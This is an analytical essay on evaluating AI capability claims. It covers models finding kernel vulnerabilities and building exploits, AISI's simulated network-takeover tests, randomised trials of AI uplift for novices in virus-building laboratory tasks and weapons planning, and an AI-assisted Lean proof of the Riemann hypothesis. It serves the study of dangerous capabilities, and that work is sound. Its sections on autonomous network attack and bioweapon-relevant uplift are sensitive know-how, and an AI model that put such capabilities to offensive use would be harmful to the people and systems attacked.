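
Semgrep, which also sells security software, replied ten days after the announcement with *Needles and haystacks* (2026), arguing that pointing a model at the flaw removes the hard part of the task. To test this, the company gave five models either the whole file or only the flawed function, with a plain request to find the vulnerability, and ran each version eight times per model.

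When the models were given the entire OpenBSD file, only one of the 40 attempts named the right function as its main finding and explained part of the flaw. Given just that function, Claude Opus 4.6 explained the flaw completely in one of eight attempts and mostly in the other seven. On the entire FreeBSD file, GPT-5.4 put the right function first in two of eight attempts, while Opus 4.6 usually got to it after first proposing another flaw. When given only the function, all three flagship models (Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) recognised the type of flaw every time.

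Those figures support Semgrep's main point, but not the claim in its summary that no model found either flaw without "extremely revealing hints". In the function-only test, nobody told the models what the flaw was. Semgrep's top grade for FreeBSD also required one particular detail that no model supplied, so part of the apparent failure comes from strict grading.

A second replication makes the failures on whole files seem less significant. In *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models*, Vidoc Security, another vendor, describes having a model divide a file into chunks. Separate copies of the model then examine one chunk each and may consult other files. The company ran this procedure three times per flaw with both Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. Both models found the FreeBSD flaw every time. Opus 4.6 also found the OpenBSD flaw all three times, but GPT-5.4 never did.

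Opus 4.6 missed the OpenBSD flaw in all eight of Semgrep's whole-file attempts but found it in all three of Vidoc's attempts. The model could therefore find the flaw without a person picking out the function, and it would have been wrong to conclude otherwise from Semgrep's result. Eight failures were weak evidence anyway, since they are compatible with a success rate as high as 31 percent. But the difference between the results probably had little to do with luck, because Vidoc had changed the test conditions by having the model do the narrowing that Fort had done by hand.

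People had still chosen a file they knew was flawed, and Opus 4.6 is not a small model. Vidoc didn't attempt an exploit either. Both models had only partial success with two other published flaws, in FFmpeg and wolfSSL.

### Scanning everything

Fort's next experiment, described in *System Over Model*, dealt more directly with the objection. It used a scanner that sends every file in a project to a cheap model. One request produces a short briefing on the file, a second looks for flaws, and several rounds of sceptical review then discard weak findings. The prompts favour memory errors, which include both of the disputed flaws, but contain nothing specific to either flaw.

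He first ran the scanner on the FreeBSD file, before and after the repair. Three of the models had also been in the earlier test:

| Model | Function alone: flawed version flagged | Function alone: repaired version flagged | Scanner: flawed version flagged | Scanner: repaired version flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120b | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| GPT-OSS-20b | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
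| Qwen3 32B | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 1 of 3 |

With the scanner, the models missed the flaw more often but raised fewer false alarms about it. For these three models combined, a flag multiplied the odds that the flaw was present by about 2.3 in the first test and by 6 in the second. These figures are based on very few results, and they may leave out other false alarms in the same file.

The scanner handles each file separately, so it should do about as well on this file when it scans the whole system. The file-level test is therefore much better evidence of unaided discovery than the function-level test, though it doesn't show that anyone would have noticed the finding.

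Fort then used GPT-5.4-nano, OpenAI's smallest model at the time, to scan the whole FreeBSD kernel, roughly 35,000 files, in ten hours. Hundreds of findings survived the automatic review. His team examined the top 30 to 40 with help from coding assistants, and some were real. A maintainer confirmed one, and FreeBSD's security team began investigating what appeared to be a memory flaw about 26 years old. All of that weekend's experiments cost under $100. This refutes the claim that a small model can find only flaws that someone has already found, although the model had the help of a scanner and human reviewers. Fort does not report finding the OpenBSD flaw this way.

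An outside test shows how much work the reviewers may have to do. In *System Over Model, Tested*, clearbluejar ran the scanner on about 50 FreeBSD files with two open-weight models, and both seemed to miss the flaw. Gemma 4 31B had hallucinated a safety check, but it found the flaw in all 17 reruns on that file, so the original miss was bad luck. With GPT-OSS-20b, the finding survived review in 11 of 14 further tries.

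False alarms were harder to eliminate. Gemma's scan had produced 30 supposedly valid findings, but only one was a real defect, and it was unrelated to the flaw clearbluejar was looking for. A further stage checked whether an attacker could reach each flaw, which cut the 30 findings to five. That stage also kept the real FreeBSD flaw in all five runs when clearbluejar supplied it separately. The model was the same throughout, so judging it only by its unfiltered output would have made it look far less useful than it was.

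It is also unclear how much of Mythos's success in finding flaws comes from the model itself. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the company and about 50 partners had found more than ten thousand serious flaws by late May. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) points out that Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in credits to the search, and that older models might have found many of the same flaws with a similar budget. In curl, a heavily audited program that other AI tools had already scanned, Mythos reported five issues, but only one was a vulnerability, and its severity was low.

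In August, Semgrep's *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here’s how they compare to Mythos* put Mythos 15th of 17 at finding one class of web flaw, behind a cheap open-weight model. The ranking is rough because Semgrep graded Mythos by a different method and ran it with settings meant for many kinds of flaw. But it still counts against any claim that Mythos is best at finding every kind of flaw.

### From a flaw to a working exploit

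The evidence that Mythos was ahead is much stronger for exploits. Carlini and colleagues had models attack flaws in the Firefox browser that Mozilla has since fixed. Opus 4.6 produced a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts, and Mythos did so 181 times.

That total depends heavily on two bugs. *The Boy That Cried Mythos*, a hostile critique from flyingpenguin, quotes Anthropic's own documentation: "almost every successful run relies on the same two now-patched bugs". Without those two, the success rate fell from 72.4 percent to 4.4 percent. The successes therefore show that Mythos could exploit two flaws very reliably, but are weak evidence that it could exploit others.

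Broader tests have since filled that gap. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports results on ExploitBench, which uses 41 old flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. Each model receives the flawed software and the repair, so it doesn't have to find the flaw itself. All the tested models could trigger flaws, but triggering a flaw falls far short of taking control. Mythos gained full control in 21 of the 41 cases. No other model did so under the same set-up, though one gained full control in two cases when it used its own custom software.

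On ExploitGym, a larger set of 898 flaws, Mythos succeeded on 157 and Opus 4.6 on 15, with a two-hour limit and the usual defences switched off. Anthropic ran its own models on both benchmarks, but the ExploitBench team checked the results and transcripts. Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which measure exploit-building, and put Mythos roughly seven months ahead of the earlier trend.

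AISLE's experiments have no bearing on this lead, because nobody ran the attacks its small models described. The models gave plausible accounts of how an attack on FreeBSD might work, after Fort had told them which defences were missing. A convincing plan for an exploit may still fail on the first try, and Fort concedes that the plan he liked best might do so.

### Taking over a simulated network

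*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes how the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested whether Mythos could carry out a whole attack. The main test was a simulated company network called The Last Ones. An attacker has to complete 32 steps to take it over, and AISI thinks a human expert would need about 20 hours. Mythos finished in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average. No model had finished before, and the next best, Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps.

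The testers had told the model to attack and had already given it access to the network. There were no active defenders, and setting off alarms carried no penalty. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos can attack at least small, weakly defended networks once somebody has gained access. The three successes do not refute the claim that Mythos cannot break into a well-defended company.

Mythos failed to finish a second network, Cooling Tower, which simulates an industrial site. AISI warned against concluding that the model was bad at attacking industrial equipment, since it had got stuck in the ordinary office systems. That caution was wise, because in May AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos had finished Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts and The Last Ones in six. Epoch AI adds that Anthropic's partners had been using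 this stronger version since April 7, so the failure AISI published in April came from an early version and was a poor guide to the model people had.

Other models soon caught up with the first result. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in two of ten attempts, and AISI later reported three successes. Ten attempts are too few to rank models with such similar scores. Two successes are compatible with a true success rate of about 3 to 56 percent, and three are compatible with a rate of about 7 to 65 percent.

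Kimi K3, an open-weight model, later finished once in ten attempts. An official report from NIST, the US standards agency, says this one success indicates that the model "is capable of autonomously attacking small, weakly defended and vulnerable" networks. That inference is reasonable if "capable" means that the model sometimes succeeds, because nothing gets through 32 dependent steps by blind luck. The evidence for reliable success is much weaker, since one success in ten is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from 0.3 to 45 percent.

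Kimi K3 averaged 17 steps, against 28.5 for the leading American models. Opus 4.6, which had never finished, averaged about the same as Kimi K3. The averages suggest that the two are about equally good and that Kimi K3 finished because of a lucky run. Judging by completions alone would credit Kimi K3 with a capability that Opus 4.6 lacks.

### When a hint can be automated

Fort and his critics disagree about whether choosing the function was help with the key step. The answer depends on whether a system could have provided the same help without knowing about the flaw. A program could split an operating system into its functions and show them to a model one at a time, eventually reaching the flawed FreeBSD function that Fort chose. Even the hint about wraparound could come from a stock list of twenty questions to ask about every function, though that would take twenty times as many queries.

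A success with help of this kind therefore counts for more than Semgrep's needle comparison suggests. But the program would also show the model every sound function. If there were 100,000 of them and the model wrongly flagged 1 percent, the reviewers would have about 1,000 false alarms to read along with the one real flaw, and with the twenty questions they might have 20,000. A model like GPT-OSS-20b, which flagged the repaired function every time in Fort's first test, could produce more false alarms than they could read. So whether recognising a flaw amounts to finding it depends largely on how well the model does the third task in the table, rejecting sound code. Mythos had an advantage there, because it could run the code and see whether its guess was right.

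But if the prompt describes the particular mistake, only someone who already knew the answer could have written it, so a scanner could not have supplied it in advance. The model's success is then evidence only that it can follow an explanation. Models that lack the ability would often succeed too, as with the hints in the earlier calculation.

Fort's first test refutes the claim that no small model can recognise the FreeBSD flaw, but not the claim that no small model can find it unaided. His scanner casts serious doubt on the second claim if "unaided" allows the kind of software that Mythos also had, though people would still have had to pick the finding out from hundreds of others. Nobody in these tests got a small model to find the OpenBSD flaw without first choosing the file or the function. The claim that none can is therefore unrefuted, but the attempts to refute it have been few and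 inexpensive.

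## Novices in a biology laboratory, with and without AI

When a beginner uses a chatbot to learn laboratory work, the person does the task and the model only advises. If the experiment works, it is hard to tell how much the advice helped. Evaluators therefore try to measure uplift, which is how much better people do a task with AI than with the resources they would otherwise have.

### Why uplift needs a comparison group

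*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), a study by Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights, sets out the standard definition of uplift, which measures a model's help against what people could achieve with other public tools, such as a search engine. The researchers accept that red teaming can produce "existence proofs" of dangerous capabilities, but they don't think it can show that a model systematically helps non-experts. One of their examples is a 2023 classroom exercise in which chatbots gave non-scientists sensitive biological information. No group worked without chatbots, so nobody knows what the students would have found on their own.

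Encouraging results need the same check. Scientific American's *AI-powered smart goggles are helping novice scientists perform like experts* describes junior scientists who trained for a week with an AI system called LabOS. A professor could not tell their results on one procedure from those of experts. This refutes the claim that juniors can't match experts after a week with the system. To credit the system with their success, we would also need to know how well juniors do after a week of ordinary teaching.

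Researchers can't watch the same person learn the work once with AI and once without, because anyone who has done it once is no longer a beginner. Instead, they divide people at random into two groups, one with AI and one without, and compare the results. This gives an average effect, but it doesn't show which of the successful AI users would have failed without the AI.

### Four finishers with AI and five without

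Active Site, a nonprofit that tests AI in biology, ran the largest trial of this kind in the summer of 2025. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, report that the 153 participants were mostly undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. Researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use AI models and the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. Both groups had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory, with goals to meet but no instructions.

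The AI group could use any of the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that block dangerous requests. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each sample came from.

The main measure was whether a participant completed three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA, and producing a virus that cannot multiply on its own. Together these tasks model the work of building a virus from a known genetic sequence. There was also a warm-up task and an extension. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* gives the success rates for each task:

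| Task | Internet alone | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid (warm-up) | 78% | 82% |
| Growing human cells (core) | 55% | 69% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 18% | 16% |
| Producing the virus (core) | 12% | 18% |
| Measuring RNA (extension) | 7% | 10% |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 5.2% (4 of 77) |

In Active Site's study, four beginners completed the core steps of making a virus in eight weeks with a chatbot's help, and five people completed them without AI. Each of the four successes with AI refutes the claim that no novice with AI can complete these steps in that time. But they are no evidence that the AI made the difference, since five people did so without it. If Active Site had tested only the AI group, any one of its four successes would have looked like proof that AI had made novices dangerous.

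Even if nobody in the internet group had finished, one finisher in the AI group would have been weak evidence that AI helped, because a lone finisher would have been in that group about half the time if AI had no effect. The test that Hong and colleagues used would have required five finishers with AI and none without to reach significance at the usual 5 percent level. A single success would be strong evidence that AI helped only if researchers already knew that almost nobody succeeds without it, and before this trial experts disagreed widely about that.

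The reported P value of 0.759 is the probability that the AI group would have done at least this well if AI made no difference, not the probability that AI is useless. If nine people were going to finish with or without AI, chance would put at least four of them in the AI group about 76 percent of the time.

The finishers also seem to have been unusually able. Participants had to succeed with the cells before attempting the virus task, so finishing meant succeeding at both the DNA and virus tasks. If success at those two tasks were unrelated, we would expect about two finishers in each group. Both groups had more, which suggests that some participants were good at everything. The main result therefore depends heavily on which group those few people happened to join. Active Site acknowledges that "one or two lucky participants can swing the result". With two more finishers, the AI group would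 have been ahead.

### What the null result rules out

A null result, one with no significant difference between the groups, needs as much scrutiny as a success. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of 18.8 percent without AI and 40.4 percent with it. The actual rates were so much lower that the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting an effect if AI doubled the odds of finishing, and a 73 percent chance if AI tripled them.

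The AI group's completion rate was 0.79 times the internet group's, with a correspondingly wide confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. AI might have cut the rate to about a quarter or raised it to more than two and a half times what it was with the internet alone.

The counts contain a little more information than "not significant" does. If AI had no effect, the chance that exactly four of the nine finishers would be in the AI group is about 25 percent. If it doubled the odds of finishing, the chance is about 10 percent, and if it tripled them, about 4 percent. The result is therefore about 6 times as likely if AI had no effect as if it tripled the odds, but only about 2.4 times as likely as if it doubled them. To have a 90 percent chance of detecting a doubling, researchers would need roughly 450 people in each group, about six times as many as Active Site had.

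The AI group did better on other measures. Its members grew the cells successfully about six days earlier on average, and with fewer attempts. Among people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, 80 percent succeeded at this task with AI and 63 percent without, a statistically significant difference. This is decent evidence that AI gave some help, although it is one of many comparisons and the difference among all participants was not quite significant.

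The AI group was also ahead at 21 of 22 intermediate steps (Active Site's summary counts 16 of 17). This is weaker evidence than it would be if the steps were independent. A group that gets more people past the first step of a task will probably be ahead at the second step too.

After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI raises success on a typical similar task by a factor of 1.42, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. They concluded that the AI models of mid-2025 did not substantially increase novices' completion of complex laboratory work but were associated with a modest benefit. This conclusion is fair, though the evidence for a modest benefit comes more from the pooled model and the intermediate steps than from the main measure.

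### What forecasters expected

Before the results were known, 77 people predicted them for the Forecasting Research Institute. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports median predictions of 12 percent completion without AI and 27 percent with it. Virologists were furthest off, predicting 30 and 40 percent. Superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, came closest, predicting 8 and 16 percent.

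The trial was too small to settle whether AI doubles the odds, but large enough to refute the median forecast that 27 percent of the AI group would finish. If the true rate had been 27 percent, the chance that four or fewer of the 77 people would finish would have been about one in a million. The four successes are compatible with a true rate between about 1.4 and 13 percent.

Parry and colleagues asked the forecasters for the chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that would kill at least 100,000 people or do a trillion dollars of damage. Sixty-five of them answered again after learning the results. Twenty-six lowered their estimates, 30 left them unchanged and nine raised them, and the median fell from 0.3 to 0.2 percent. That seems a sensible response to evidence about one group of possible attackers.

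The median forecaster predicted that 7 percent of the AI group would finish if the trial were repeated in 2026 with newer models. The forecasters had earlier been too optimistic about AI and may have overcorrected, given what researchers have since found in the participants' conversations.

### Bad advice and unpractised users

A natural explanation for the null result is that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, which people learn by doing and which is hard to put into words. A chatbot can describe how to handle cells, but a beginner still needs practice to do it well. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, which fits this explanation.

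But a later study, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), found that the models had often been wrong. Researchers from SecureBio and RAND reviewed the AI group's transcripts and notebooks for the DNA task. Before doing anything by hand, participants had to choose the right materials from a list, which was purely a computing problem. The original analysis had counted 56 people as choosing correctly, but many of them had ordered several items, only some of which were right. By their last attempt, only 29 people were using both the right materials and a suitable method.

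Twelve people succeeded, which is 21 percent of the 56 who had seemed to choose correctly but 41 percent of the 29 who could have succeeded, so the manual work was less of an obstacle than it had appeared. If all 60 people who ordered materials had received perfect advice and succeeded at the same rate, about 25 would have completed the task, twice as many as did. That estimate is probably too high, because the people who spotted bad advice may also have been more careful at the bench.

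The novices' skill with AI may also have mattered. All participants had four hours of training in using AI before the trial, and the AI group sent an average of 23 prompts a day. Yet 40 percent of that group never uploaded an image, though a photograph might have helped a model diagnose what had gone wrong. Heavier users did no better at growing cells. Luca Righetti, a senior author on the trial, stresses in a piece for METR (2026) that such trials measure a model together with its users' skill, and may underestimate what the model could do for people who learn to use it well.

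The models have also changed since the trial, so it is weak evidence about what novices could do with today's models. It began with OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, among others, and GPT-5 arrived only in its last few weeks. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants and handle badly written prompts better.

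### Zhang and colleagues' computer-based study

Novices gained much more from AI on computer-based tasks. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology problems from eight sets, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Forty-seven, who had technical backgrounds, worked either with several AI models and the internet or with the internet alone. The other ten alternated between these two conditions from task to task. The paper reports that novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate than those without it, with a 95 percent interval of 2.63 to 6.87.

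The figure of 4.16 is an odds ratio, and reading it as a ratio of accuracies exaggerates the difference. Accuracy rose roughly 3.4-fold, from about 5 percent to just over 17 percent. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) repeats the 4.16 as a ratio of accuracies. The improvement was large, but the novices with AI were still wrong most of the time.

On a test of practical virology questions, novices scored 5.1 percent without AI and 27.7 percent with it, while experts without AI scored 22.2 percent. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, so their score isn't an upper limit on what experts can do.

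The models often did better without the novices. On one set of molecular biology questions, a model alone scored 49.2 percent and novices with AI scored 25.3 percent. Many participants double-checked the models' answers or hesitated when two models disagreed, and those who deferred more to the models tended to score higher. So an uplift study can badly understate what a model can do alone. There were exceptions, such as a broad set of very hard questions, where novices with AI scored 27.8 percent and the best model alone scored 21.1 percent.

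Zhang and colleagues' result doesn't conflict with Active Site's, because the first study measured how well novices answered questions and the second measured how well they did laboratory work. If a model can answer a question, the novice only has to pass the answer on. In the laboratory, the novice has to apply a correct answer by hand over several weeks, and one mistake can ruin a sample. The internet group also had eight weeks to find the same information more slowly.

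One of Zhang and colleagues' own results also supports this. On a long virology problem, they gave every participant the key scientific paper, and the AI group lost its advantage, scoring 53 percent to the internet group's 58 percent. Perhaps AI had mostly been helping people find information, which the paper now gave them. This evidence is weak, though, because the researchers accidentally left out part of the task's instructions and the models sometimes refused to help.

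For someone assessing risk, the computer-based study is better evidence about planning and design, while the Active Site trial is better evidence about practical work. A high score on planning and design does not refute the claim that a novice cannot do the practical work. Neither study covered the whole route from an idea to a weapon. Even in the Active Site trial, participants received all the equipment and materials and did the tasks as separate exercises.

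### The Los Alamos pilot

An earlier pilot shows how easily a small trial can make AI seem to help novices. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues recruited ten Los Alamos National Laboratory employees who had no laboratory experience and asked them to make harmless bacteria produce a protein. Five had OpenAI's o1 model and the internet, and five had the internet alone. Three of the five with AI succeeded on the first attempt, compared with one of the five without it.

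The AI group had three successes and the internet group had one. If AI had no effect, chance would still produce a gap at least that large in the AI group's favour about 26 percent of the time. After a second attempt, the AI group had four successes. The internet group had either two or three, because the paper describes one additional success, which would make two, but gives a total of three.

Experts also helped people who were stuck, sometimes by suggesting another prompt, so some successes depended on help that came from neither the AI nor the internet. Romero-Severson and colleagues conclude only that the results are consistent with uplift. Los Alamos National Laboratory goes further in a notice, announcing that the findings "show ways AI can uplift the skills of novice actors". The study had ten participants, too few to establish that AI helps, though the results can suggest how it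 might.

The pilot's task may also have been too easy. If most people can finish without AI, AI can do little to improve the result. Romero-Severson and colleagues therefore recommend tasks that hardly anyone in the comparison group can complete. But a task can also be too hard, as in the Active Site trial, where hardly anyone in either group finished the full sequence. Tasks with many separately scored steps are a good compromise, because they can show whether AI helped with individual steps even when participants don't finish.

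### Trials with newer models

The more recent trials have mostly tested plans, which is much cheaper than testing laboratory work. Gupta and colleagues had non-experts write plans for attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Some used an Amazon model, and others used only public tools. Specialists graded the plans without knowing who had used the model. In all four areas, some of the instructions reached an expert standard, but the researchers confirmed material uplift only for radiological weapons.

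The gap between those two findings matters when arguing from a single success. One expert-level instruction from a model refutes the claim that the model cannot produce one, but it doesn't show whether the person could have found the same instruction elsewhere or could have used it.

A trial can also compare a new model with an existing one instead of with the internet. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a test of whether the company's new model helped novices plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus more than the existing model Kimi K3 did. This comparison is reasonable for a developer deciding whether to release one more model. But a new model could help novices no more than Kimi K3 does and still help them much more than a search engine. If every developer compared its model only with the last one released, small increases could add up to a large uplift that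 no single trial had measured.

Reflection's trial was small, its result was not statistically significant, and nobody tried the plans in a laboratory. The company says it has begun laboratory trials for more capable models. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2, its published report on the model's testing, includes an exploratory evaluation by Sequitur Research. According to *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026), the evaluation measures how much of a simulated laboratory workflow GPT-6.2 Astra can carry out on its own. Because it has no human participants, it can't measure uplift, but it may become more relevant as laboratories automate.

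### Which claims a trial can refute, and for whom

The claim that AI gives novices no help with this work is about the difference between two completion rates, so one person finishing cannot refute it. Five people in the internet group finished, so about 13 of the 77 AI users would have had to finish for the difference to be statistically significant.

A developer usually wants to defend a weaker claim, such as that a model does not raise novices' success by more than some factor. A trial can support that claim if the whole confidence interval lies below the factor. Active Site's main result therefore supports the claim that mid-2025 models did not triple the completion rate, but not the claim that they did not double it.

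Either claim covers only people like the participants, who were paid beginners in the Boston area and were not allowed help from other people. A group of attackers could divide the work, practise for longer than eight weeks or ask a friend with a biology degree. But the group might struggle to get the equipment that Active Site supplied.

More than half of the novices in the comparison group, who worked without AI, learned to grow human cells, which the researchers had expected to be difficult. In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) warn biosecurity professionals against relying on inexperience to stop attackers, because the simplest routes to misuse need only basic skills. A finding of no uplift means that AI added little to a danger that may already have been considerable.

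The results from novices provide little evidence for or against claims about trained biologists. A specialist in a neighbouring field might need only a few missing facts, and would be more likely to notice the kind of bad advice that misled the novices. Righetti wants researchers to start piloting trials with experts, but expects these trials to be much harder to run. Experts are difficult to recruit, many could finish the novices' tasks without AI, and for novel research there may be no agreed way to tell whether a participant has succeeded.

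## AI-assisted mathematical proofs

Mathematics is one kind of new research in which people agree on how to judge success. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI model, Claude. Bernhard Riemann posed the problem in 1859, and it had become the most famous unsolved problem in mathematics. Outside checkers confirmed the proof within a day.

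This is about as strong as evidence from a single success can be. It refutes the claim that AI cannot contribute to a proof at this level. It is harder to determine how much Claude could have done without Alpöge, or how often it could do something similar.

### What the proof establishes

The hypothesis concerns the zeta function. For any number s greater than 1, the function is the sum

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

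Riemann extended the zeta function to complex numbers, which have a real and an imaginary part and can be pictured as points on a plane. The function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and at infinitely many other points. The Riemann hypothesis is that all the other points have a real part of exactly 1/2, so they lie on one vertical line.

The positions of the zeros of the Riemann zeta function determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) explains that the hypothesis gives the best possible limit on how far the count of primes can stray from its expected value. In October, OpenAI had proved that no zero has a real part above 7/8. According to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), this limits the error in the count of primes below x to roughly x^(7/8). The Riemann hypothesis lowers the limit to roughly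 x^(1/2). For primes below 10²⁴, the limit drops from about 10²¹ to about 10¹².

The Riemann hypothesis has the same form as "no swan is black". One nontrivial zero off the critical line would refute it, but computers have checked trillions of zeros without proving anything about the rest. Popper's asymmetry between refuting and proving a universal claim applies to evidence from examining cases one at a time. A proof would cover all the zeros at once by deduction.

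### How Lean checks a proof

The proof is about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language for writing mathematics so precisely that a computer can check it. Alpöge published no ordinary paper. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, defines a formal proof as one that has been checked exhaustively, usually by computer, down to the foundations of mathematics and the rules of logic. In Lean, a small program called the kernel does this checking. It accepts a step only if the step follows from the axioms or earlier steps, so it rejects any proof with a gap.

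The kernel can't check whether a formal statement means what its author intended. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's blog, illustrates this with Fermat's Last Theorem, according to which no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. A hastily written Lean version that leaves out "positive" is false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³ is a counterexample.

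Buzzard also looked at 290 theorems that OpenAI released with Lean code in October. For about 38 of them, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that it did, but anyone who read only "checked in Lean" would give the model too much credit. Tao (2026), in *Palomar*, adds that one can cheat in a proof by assuming extra axioms.

On November 21, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified both the statement and the proof. Mathlib is Lean's shared library of mathematics. The certification follows four questions that Buzzard had posted nine days earlier:

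| What could be wrong | What the communities found |
|---|---|
| The formal statement is not really the Riemann hypothesis | It is Mathlib's own statement, which experts had already vetted |
| The code does not compile | Dozens of people compiled it without errors |
| The code proves something else | Two independent tools matched its theorem to Mathlib's statement |
| The kernel has a bug | Several checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the proof |

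The last possibility was a real concern. Breitner (2026) recalls in *Riemann con leche* that people briefly found many more bugs in Lean's kernel and other proof checkers in 2026, as AI models became good at finding them. Breitner responded by writing a checker called con-leche. It comes with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false proof, assuming standard set theory, and it accepted Alpöge's proof.

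*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) records that one checker timed out on five of the 175,187 files. People could have called this a failure or dismissed it, depending on what they wanted to believe about the proof. Sutherland raised the checker's time limit and reran the five files, which then passed. The assumption that the files only needed more time is the sort of auxiliary hypothesis Popper approved of, because the rerun could have shown that it was wrong.

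Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports separate checks at the University of Waterloo. All the files compiled, and the main theorems depended only on Lean's three standard axioms. Those theorems include a wider result, the generalized Riemann hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, which resemble the zeta function. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #196*, Anthropic then used Claude to cut the proof to 76,000 lines. Rubinstein's checks also confirmed the shorter version.

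### Why luck and scoring errors drop out

In most of the earlier cases, a recorded success might have been a scoring mistake. Here, the same mistake would have to occur in several independently written programs, including one that has been proved reliable. Anyone with a big enough computer can repeat the check. The result meets Popper's requirement of a reproducible effect, because the mathematical proof will pass every time, even if Claude never finds another.

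Claude also could not have produced the proof by guessing, because the theorems depend on nearly 1.5 million definitions and results, all of which had to pass. Memory is an equally poor explanation, since nobody had published a correct proof. The chance that a system with nothing to contribute would produce this result is so close to zero that the refutation is almost deductive.

The refutation still depends on Claude having contributed, which Lean cannot check because its kernel checks a proof the same way whoever wrote it. The best outside evidence is the proof's length, 17 million lines. The journalist Kai Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, estimates that this is more than all the Lean code humans have ever written, so Alpöge can't have typed it by hand. That shows only that AI wrote the formal version. The main evidence that Claude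 also supplied mathematical ideas is Alpöge's own account. Alpöge works for Anthropic, which benefits from the credit going to Claude. But a mathematician who has just proved the Riemann hypothesis also has a strong reason to keep the credit, so I find the account believable.

### Who did what

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes long passages from Alpöge's letter announcing the proof. In them, Alpöge describes a division of labour that changed as the work went on.

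Alpöge set the direction. He wanted to combine two quite different ideas that already worked together in a "toy setting", a simplified version of the problem. He writes that after he guided the work to the right analogue of that setting, "Claude began to leave me in awe".

He gives one example of what came next. Mathematicians had long ago proved an analogue of the Riemann hypothesis for function fields, where polynomials take the place of whole numbers. One proof, by Stepanov, relies on multiplicity, the fact that a function can vanish several times at the same point. Whole numbers have no obvious equivalent. The ideas from the toy setting led Alpöge and Claude to imitate multiplicity with a chain of operations called theta lifts. Claude suggested using √X steps in the chain for a sum over primes up to X. Alpöge says that Claude made tens of suggestions as striking as this one, and that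 it "far outpaced me near the finish line".

Alpöge chose the problem and the approach, he and Claude developed it together, and Claude led in the later stages. This account is a participant's recollection, and it picks out the suggestions that worked. It also omits a third contributor. Mowshowitz notes that the letter's timeline starts on October 6 with a result from OpenAI, also based on a Stepanov-style method, and ends on November 16.

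Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude*, objects to headlines that credit AI alone, stressing that Alpöge is an exceptional mathematician who guided the work over several months and didn't just type in "Solve Riemann". This is right, so the proof does not refute the claim that Claude cannot prove the Riemann hypothesis unaided.

Marcus goes further and concludes that, as far as he can tell, current AI could *not* have done it alone. The proof doesn't show that either, because succeeding with Alpöge's help doesn't mean the help was necessary. To find out, someone would have to give the same model the same problem without Alpöge, and without any trace of the finished proof in its training data or on the web, which gets harder to ensure over time.

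### The attempt that failed in August

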